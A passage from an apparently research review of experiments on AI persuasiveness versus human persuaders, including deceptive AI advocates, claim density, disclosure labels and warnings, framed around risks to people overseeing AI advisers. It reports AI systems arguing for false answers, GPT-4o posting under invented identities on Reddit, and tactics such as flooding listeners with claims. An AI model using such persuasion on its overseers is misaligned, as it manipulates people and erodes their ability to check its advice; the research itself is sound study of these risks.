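| Quiz takers chose the promoted answer when it was incorrect | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy with a truthful persuader | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy with a deceptive persuader | 62.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it was truthful and did more harm when it was deceptive, and all of these differences were statistically significant. Its advantage was about three times as large for incorrect answers (10.3 points) as for correct ones (3.5 points). Some of that gap arose because quiz takers already knew many of the answers, so a truthful persuader had little room to raise their scores and a deceptive one had plenty of room to lower them.

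A second experiment replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracies. It had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the question types that both experiments used. This comparison only partly replicated the first result. Quiz takers chose the correct answer about equally often with a truthful DeepSeek (91.9%) and a truthful human (89.8%), but DeepSeek talked them into the incorrect answer more often than humans did (34.7% against 28.2%). The researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two experiments, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude.

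The AI systems also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, while the humans stayed level. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for an incorrect answer, and DeepSeek showed the same pattern. Quiz takers seem to have noticed that the AI was wrong on questions they knew. Someone who is sure that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon learns that an adviser who argues for "Lassie Armstrong" can be wrong. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

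This is the old habit of remembering who was wrong, and here it worked within ten questions. It worked because the quiz takers could sometimes judge the adviser from their own knowledge, which an overseer may not be able to do on the questions where advice matters most. The quiz takers may also have come to recognise the AI systems' style, since Liu and colleagues found that both systems repeated the same rhetorical patterns much more than the humans did.

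To explain why Claude was more persuasive, Liu and colleagues analysed the wording of the chats. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Claude also used more maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express total conviction. Quiz takers were more likely to go along with persuaders who used many of these words. In a statistical model that included length, emotional tone and several kinds of confident or cautious wording, only maximizers clearly accounted for part of Claude's advantage. Their estimated contribution was about 1.5 points, or a fifth of the total.

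People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which is reasonable with advisers who sound less sure when they know less. This habit would mislead them about a persuader that can sound completely certain of either answer. However, the researchers did not vary the wording experimentally, so the effect may come from some other feature of Claude's writing that accompanies maximizers. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

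### Why the average was zero

By the end of 2025, the combined evidence still seemed to show that AI systems were no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) put the results of seven studies on a common scale and averaged them. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and included the first version of the quiz study. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero, and the true value probably lay between −0.05 and 0.09.

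That average combined single-message studies with conversations. Seven of the twelve estimates came from studies in which people read one message, mostly written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models that were already several years old. The other five came from conversations with GPT-4 or Claude, in which the model could answer each objection as it came up instead of having to guess it in advance. If AI systems do slightly worse than people with single messages but better in conversation, the two effects can cancel out. The estimates varied a great deal, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The running average also started below zero with the earliest studies and rose as newer ones were added.

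The meta-analysis supports this explanation only weakly. When Hölbling and colleagues compared conversations with single messages, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. After they accounted for the topic and the AI model, conversations were more persuasive by about half a standard deviation. But they estimated six quantities from twelve data points, and the same analysis found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests the results may reflect noise. The meta-analysis covered work up to May 2025, before the experiments against champion debaters and professional canvassers, which compare humans and AI systems in conversation much more directly.

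### How well listeners told true from false

The quiz allows a direct calculation of discernment. With human persuaders, quiz takers chose the promoted answer 85.1% of the time when it was correct and 35.4% when it was not, a difference of about 50 points. With Claude, the difference was 43 points. About half of the promoted answers were incorrect, so when quiz takers chose the answer a human was promoting, they were right about 71% of the time, compared with 66% for Claude. Claude's greater skill helped false claims more than true ones, as in the arithmetic example of the better persuader, but the loss was much smaller.

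Most of this discernment came from what the quiz takers already knew. Somebody who ignored the persuader and got 70% right would agree with truthful persuaders 70% of the time and with deceptive ones 30% of the time, a difference of 40 points. Accuracy is a better measure of whether the advice helped. Averaged over truthful and deceptive questions, quiz takers got 70.2% right with human persuaders and 68.8% with Claude, compared with 70.2% for those who worked alone. With DeepSeek the average was 70.7%, compared with 75.3% for people who took the same quiz alone. The quiz takers had been warned and had money at stake, but on average they would have done at least as well by ignoring the chat. Nobody had told them, though, that half of the advice would be wrong.

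In the conspiracy experiments, the average listener moved about as far towards a false claim as away from one, so a moderate change of mind was almost no evidence of whether the persuader was right. Very large changes were more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for one. If equal numbers hear each case, about 70% of such changes are away from the theory, and so usually towards the truth. Part of this difference may be due to the scale, because participants started at 55 on average and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

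Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. Those who trusted it less resisted good arguments as well as bad ones, so general wariness did not help people tell true claims from false ones. Trust can also depend on things unrelated to accuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

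People were more discerning about what they would say in public. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for one from Claude, Gemini or Grok, the proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, with no statistically significant increase for any of the three, although private belief had risen by 16 to 23 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might be spreading something false because it can damage their reputation. If that is right, an overseer who has to defend a decision publicly may judge advice more strictly than one who only forms an opinion, but these participants never had to publish anything.

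## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz were other participants, with no special training in persuasion. For their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the best human persuaders they could find and paid them to do well. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three experiments were about ten British policy questions, and in the fourth the persuaders asked for money.

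The researchers started with 132 members of the public, because earlier studies had mostly compared AI with ordinary people. To find talented amateurs, they held a three-week, four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade strangers, and they invited roughly the best tenth. The debaters had competed for nine years on average, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, voting for the ones they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same positions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

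The top four persuaders in each of the three stronger groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, typically about £8, based on how well they did compared with the AI. The effects in the table are percentage-point shifts relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
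|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved listeners by about 13 points. Their instructions were to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study of 77,000 people. They beat the human persuaders on all ten policy questions.

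The researchers found little sign that the group averages hid a few people who were as good as the AI. They estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same experiments. The method they used pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which guards against mistaking luck for talent. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's (some debaters had two scores because they took part in both experiments). Chance alone would have produced about 16 such scores if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

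The format may have put the humans at a disadvantage. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. They were also writing to strangers, so the experiments did not test messages from a friend or a family doctor, which may work better because the reader already trusts the sender. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the groups tested, and canvassers might do better face to face.

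### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment used real money, because listeners give up nothing when they change a rating. The AI's opponents were 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act than at changing their opinions. This time they told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what an individual donation achieves. After the conversation, listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

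Compared with the control group, listeners gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave larger amounts. Listeners also found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers, though people who have just been convinced may rate their partner higher on everything.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, fairly objects that this result may not carry over to real donations because the sums were fractions of a pound. People may give away an unexpected pound more easily than they would sign up for a monthly payment. But the canvassers asked for the same sums, so the small stakes do not explain why they raised a third as much as the AI.

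### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. They invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, and 43 came. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own transcripts, see how far each conversation had shifted the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

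The debaters did learn from this. They wrote 19% more words per message and made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their average effect went up by only 1.0 point, though, which could be due to chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind afterwards. (The first figure is larger than the 4.6 in the table because the table uses the AI's average over three experiments, and the AI did better than that in the first.)

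Slowing down the AI worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers now made some of the AI systems write at human length and speed. Adding a delay was easy, but the models did not keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore gave them a new limit each day to correct for the days before:

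new limit = (human average − share of conversations done × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of conversations done)

For example, if humans average 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the AI's limit for the second half is (54 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 48 words. By the end, the AI's messages averaged 55 words.

At this length and speed, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the true difference was probably within 1.7 points of zero. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version.

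Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slower one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship was logarithmic, so doubling the number of claims increased persuasion by about the same amount whether a persuader went from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

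Listeners' ratings fit this explanation too. When the AI had to slow down and write less, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by only about half as much, and they found it more human. If warmth had been the AI's main advantage, enjoyment and feeling understood should have fallen the most.

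The evidence for claim density is still partly indirect, because slowing down the AI changed several things. Its messages contained fewer words as well as fewer claims, and listeners had a minute and a half to think between messages. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the researchers did not vary the two separately. The coached debaters' figures imply that they made only four or five claims per conversation. The slower AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters must have had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims.

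Two other explanations fit the results less well. Human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The AI also used fewer words of total conviction than the humans did, so it did not win by sounding certain, although that had seemed to explain part of Claude's advantage in the quiz.

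It is also unclear why making more claims should persuade people. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility is the most worrying for an overseer. A long list is a reasonable sign of a strong case when an adviser can think of many arguments only for things that are true, but not when it can produce 37 claims for any conclusion.

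### What the listeners noticed

An automated system picked out the factual claims in the persuaders' messages and checked them by searching the web. The correlation between how much of what a persuader wrote was false and how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the differences in suspicion. Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both persuaded them about equally well.

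Mistakes by the automated checker would weaken the correlation somewhat. The listeners also had little reason to check anything, since being wrong about British policy had no consequences for them. Even so, this is close to a direct test of whether people can sense that a persuader is making things up, and they hardly could. In the conspiracy experiments, too, an AI that invented more of its evidence did not reliably persuade people less.

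Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is more optimistic about earlier experiments, in which evidence and argument were also what persuaded people. Stafford considers this good news for human rationality, and it does count against the idea that AI persuades by exploiting emotional weaknesses. But responding to evidence helps people only if the evidence is sound, and these listeners could not tell whether it was, so how well informed they ended up depended on which persuader they got. Some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

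No kind of listener was clearly immune. The researchers divided listeners into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of them. Knowing more about the issue helped a little, as the AI's lead was about 5 points among better informed listeners and about 7 points among less informed ones. Initial opposition also offered little protection, since 48% of the people who opposed a policy at the start supported it after talking to the AI. Some of them probably began near the middle of the scale, where a small shift could change their side.

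The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. Listeners could see that it was arguing for one side, but they did not know who it was or what instructions it had. This gave them little basis for discounting its arguments, and people who do know these things might respond differently. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing listeners a chatbot's instructions to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 issues in the experiment.

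Long, fast messages may also leave less room for scepticism. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's messages gave listeners less opportunity to evaluate claims and argue back than the humans' shorter, slower ones did. Someone who receives 294 words at once is busy reading and has less time to think of an objection than someone who waits a minute and a half for 54 words. Checking the claims is even less practical. At two minutes each, 12 claims would take 24 minutes to look up and 37 would take 74, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

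The AI's effects did not fade faster than the humans', which counts against this suggestion, because psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. The researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This means 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

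### Why elections look different

By late 2026, several writers were asking why AI's persuasiveness had made so little visible difference outside experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks that getting someone's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on influence operations described five that used its models,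 and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

The election result is weak evidence about AI's ability to persuade, because many other things affect how people vote. Advertisements also differ from the conversations in which AI did so well in the experiments. Chatbots that text voters are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns that used them before the midterms, in some cases to try to change voters' minds. According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, said that about 5% to 10% of people replied and that 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. Even on these higher figures, only 0.5% to 2% of the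 people who received a text exchanged that many.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure acceptance and guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to take part. When Chen and colleagues tried to attract people with an advertisement on Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw it and 73 conversations followed. If a conversation moves people by 13 points but only 0.9% of them have one, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement is about a tenth of a point. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could still persuade voters for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for traditional campaigns, but that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

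The best evidence on this gap comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and some of those then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

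Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI between an ordinary person and an average professional. That ranking covers persuasion in a very broad sense, including building relationships, holding a crowd's attention and founding new ideologies. AI could be mediocre at most of these and still be better than any debater at arguing for one conclusion in a text conversation.

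Linch also describes a case in which AI was more persuasive in the real world than in a test. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model placed at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later posted GPT-4o's comments on the forum without telling anyone, and its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The model had invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which no ordinary experiment would allow. The two percentiles measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, the AI was very effective with users who had asked to hear opposing arguments.

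### How far this reassures an overseer

Voters can ignore a text message, but an overseer's job is to read what the adviser writes. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the first step always succeeds. Overseers are in much the same position as paid participants in an experiment, or the people on the Reddit forum who asked for arguments. Kalla's result for the open conversation applies best to them, because an adviser explaining why the overseer should approve its plan does not have to wait for the topic to come up.

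The fading of the effect does little to protect overseers either, because they usually act on advice soon after hearing it. Suppose an overseer's support for releasing some software starts at 40 out of 100, and the overseer approves anything above 50. A shift of 12.9 points raises support to about 53, so the overseer approves the release. Ten months later, with only 1.9 points of the effect left, support would be back to about 42 and the overseer would reject the same proposal, but the software would have been running all that time. Fading protects voters much better, because they have weeks between most of the arguments they hear and the day they vote.

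Simon's point about existing views implies that a firm opinion, such as that no AI system should hold the company's passwords, gives an overseer some protection. But much of an overseer's work concerns new questions, such as whether a particular change to a program is safe, and on these the overseer may have no settled view for the adviser to overcome.

Using an AI adviser every day could make people more or less sceptical of it. They might get better at spotting its weak arguments, as the quiz takers seemed to do within ten questions when they knew some of the answers. They might also come to trust it as they would a colleague, which would remove its disadvantage of being a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the persuasive effect. Kalla's eight weeks of secret persuasion had almost no effect, which suggests that occasional hints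 do not build up to much. But an adviser that can make a fresh case for every decision could still sway people without its influence building up over time.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that such an AI could influence even a decision-maker who refuses to talk to it, by working on their allies and constituents and on nearly everything they read. That would take far more reach than AI had in the midterms, when most people did not reply to it. The more immediate problem is an AI adviser whose reports the overseer has already agreed to read.

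Overseers have advantages over the listeners in these experiments. They usually know that the adviser is an AI, they may be experts, and they can look things up or ask for time to think. A mistake may also harm them, whereas the listeners lost nothing by being wrong about a policy. An AI adviser may therefore not move a careful engineer by 13 points. The experiments still give reason to doubt two defences: the feeling that someone is making things up, and the assumption that a long, detailed case is probably a good one.

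An overseer can also control how the adviser communicates, which voters and debaters cannot do. An organisation could limit its AI adviser to 50 words per message and delay its replies. The second experiment suggests that this would reduce the adviser's persuasiveness to that of a very good human debater. These limits would make both sound and unsound recommendations less persuasive, and the experiment cannot show whether people who read shorter, slower advice are better at telling the two apart.

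## Telling people that the AI is an advocate

Short messages and delays change the adviser, but an organisation can also leave the adviser as it is and give the overseer a reason to discount its advice, as house buyers discount what an estate agent says. It could tell the overseer that the adviser is an AI, that people can instruct AI systems to persuade, or what instructions this AI has. Researchers have tried all three disclosures, and some work better than others.

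### Labels that identify an AI

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required this of companies that provide chatbots or other AI systems meant to deal directly with people, though companies can choose how to do it. Several earlier studies gave some reason to expect such notices to make people more sceptical, because participants preferred news and health messages when they thought a human had written them.

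*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but the researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. They chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give the labels a good chance of making a difference.

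The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points across the label conditions. Support rose 0.1 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, and 1.0 point less than among those who saw the human label. Both differences could be due to chance. The labels made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed the label. Only older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

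Conversations gave a similar result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or some other unfounded belief they held. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. In their final comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

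Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label modelled on Article 50 in the week before the law took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that aim. A third saw no notice. Another third had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's official badge for AI-generated content, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

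The label probably failed because people already knew the information in it. Of the participants who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and three in ten falsely remembered seeing a label.

In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on a post with an AI-generated image believed the post's main claim less, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there, so learning that an AI made the picture removes most of its value as evidence. But learning that an AI wrote an argument about tax policy doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

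### Arguing back with a machine

Some experiments have found that whether people think they are talking to an AI does affect how far they are persuaded, but the direction of the effect differs between experiments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant thought. Some participants believed they were talking to another participant, and others knew they were talking to an AI. Those who knew argued less, using fewer words such as "but" and "however" and giving fewer reasons for their own view, and they ended up more persuaded.

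In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Arguing also protects people from being persuaded, because thinking of reasons for what they already believe strengthens the belief.

Tomaino and Jung tested this explanation. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants read a message that they could not answer.

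Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a similar advantage for AI and found the opposite. Their 554 participants included people who debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a language model. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants did not argue less with the AI, but they found the supposed human more neutral, and this seemed to account for much of the difference.

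| Study | Format | Who the others thought was writing | Effect of thinking it was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | One message | A policy expert, or no information | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Conversation | Nearly all knew it was an AI | None detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conversation | An "expert" | None detected |
| Tomaino | Conversation | Another participant | More persuasion |
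| Ballot and colleagues | Conversation | A student, journalist or trainee | About half as much persuasion |

These results are easier to reconcile if believing that the speaker is an AI has two opposite effects. People may argue less, which makes the speaker more persuasive, but they may consider it less neutral, which makes it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues' readers could not reply to the message, so Tomaino's explanation correctly predicts that AI had no advantage there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label could hardly change how much people argued, because almost everyone knew about the AI even without the label.

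Boissin and colleagues' result is harder to explain, since their participants could reply. Perhaps an expert correcting a mistake seems no more likely to change sides than a chatbot, whereas another participant might seem more likely to, though this is only a guess. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs because health is a more personal subject, and because people may have become warier of AI by the time of their experiment.

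There may also be a simpler reason. Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This removed the most suspicious people from one group but not from the other, and suspicious people may be harder to persuade. Those left out were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

On this evidence, an overseer gains little from being reminded that the adviser is an AI, and nearly always knows it already. Tomaino's result does suggest that overseers who disagree with an AI's recommendation but see no point in replying give up one source of resistance to persuasion. They have a better reason to reply than people chatting about exercise, because an AI adviser can revise its plan in response. But coming up with reasons for an existing opinion strengthens it whether or not it is correct.

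### Showing people the instructions

The remaining third of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the same card and banner with more information. They were told which position the chatbot would argue for, and that it had instructions to change their opinion and not to reveal this during the conversation. The card quoted the instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two.

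This fits the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn over many years how others try to influence them, and they use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. For example, a shopper may take "that coat suits you" as an honest opinion from a friend but as a sales tactic from a shop assistant who earns commission. A notice should therefore help if it reveals an intention people had missed, and do little if it tells them what they already knew. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew they were talking to an AI, but many were less sure that it was trying to change their minds.

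After the conversation, participants rated statements such as "I was aware that my conversation partner was trying to persuade me" from 1 to 7. The longer notice raised these ratings by 0.7 points compared with the AI label alone. The researchers also asked whether participants had looked for flaws in the messages, argued against them in their heads or thought of contrary information. The longer notice raised this measure of counterarguing by 0.5 points.

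Participants who saw the instructions felt more manipulated and found the chatbot colder, but they were not detectably angrier. They seem to have resisted by thinking of objections rather than by taking offence. About 15% of them wrote a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They also sent slightly more messages than participants who saw no notice, so they did not protect themselves by leaving early.

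The ratings cannot prove that counterarguing caused the resistance, because participants gave them after reporting their final opinion, and someone who had not changed their mind might remember having argued more. Tomaino's experiments separately support the explanation, because people with a reason to argue with the AI also became harder to persuade.

Some of the remaining effect came from people who had missed or forgotten the notice. At the end of the survey, only 79% correctly recalled what it said about the chatbot's intentions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who took it in, which still leaves a good part of the effect. Those people were not necessarily wrong to be persuaded. Learning that a speaker wants to persuade gives a listener reason to check the speaker's facts and look for missing ones, but it does not refute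 the facts given.

The experiment also can't show which part of the notice worked. The notice revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide the aim, and any of these might have made people suspicious.

### A general warning about AI

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tried a warning that does not mention the particular AI. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that the models sometimes make honest mistakes, but that people can also "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

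Two experiments included 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued for the opposite side if a participant clearly leaned one way, and for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

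Orchinik and Rand combined the experiments and found that warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%. The true reduction was probably between 37% and 60%. The reduction was similar across topics. The first experiment measured people's choice between two charities with opposing approaches to housing, as well as their opinion ratings.

Some participants in the second experiment saw an extra sentence revealing which side the AI was instructed to argue for. The general warning alone reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and the warning with the extra sentence reduced it by 3.5 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit of up to about 3 points. The extra sentence may have added little because participants could see which side the AI was on as soon as it started arguing.

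The two papers suggest that an overseer does not need to know the adviser's exact aim to become more sceptical. People already knew they were talking to an AI, but they do not seem to have thought much about whether it might be an advocate. Most people may not yet expect a chatbot to try to persuade them, as they would expect a car salesman to.

The figure of 48% may be too low. When people answer the same question twice, extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle for reasons unrelated to the conversation. The AI usually argued towards the middle too, so some of the apparent persuasion was probably drift. For example, if opinions moved by 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and 2 points of each were drift, the warning would have reduced real persuasion from 6 points to 2, which is a cut of two thirds rather than half. The percentages in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study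 are also approximate, because the study had no group that talked about something neutral.

### Discounting true advice

The warnings made people harder to persuade, but neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment nor Orchinik and Rand's can show whether people also became more discerning, because most of the policy questions have no known right answer.

An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment as accurate, so people who saw the instructions were resisting a case made mostly of true statements. That gives some cause for concern, although their resistance may still have been sensible, since true statements can mislead too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the warning did not make them suspicious of AI in every situation. They leave to future work the question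 of whether people could pick out the false claims in a conversation, which this result does not show.

A warning can also make an AI less able to correct people's mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves or whether rent control helps the supply of housing. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to persuade these participants of the economists' view without inventing evidence or deceiving them. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others also learned about the political links of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

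Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the stronger warning, which therefore reduced the AI's effect by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, 34% gave it up completely without a warning and 22% did so after the stronger one. The warnings about party bias had significantly more effect than an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. People may respond more to hearing that an adviser favours the other side than to hearing that it makes mistakes.

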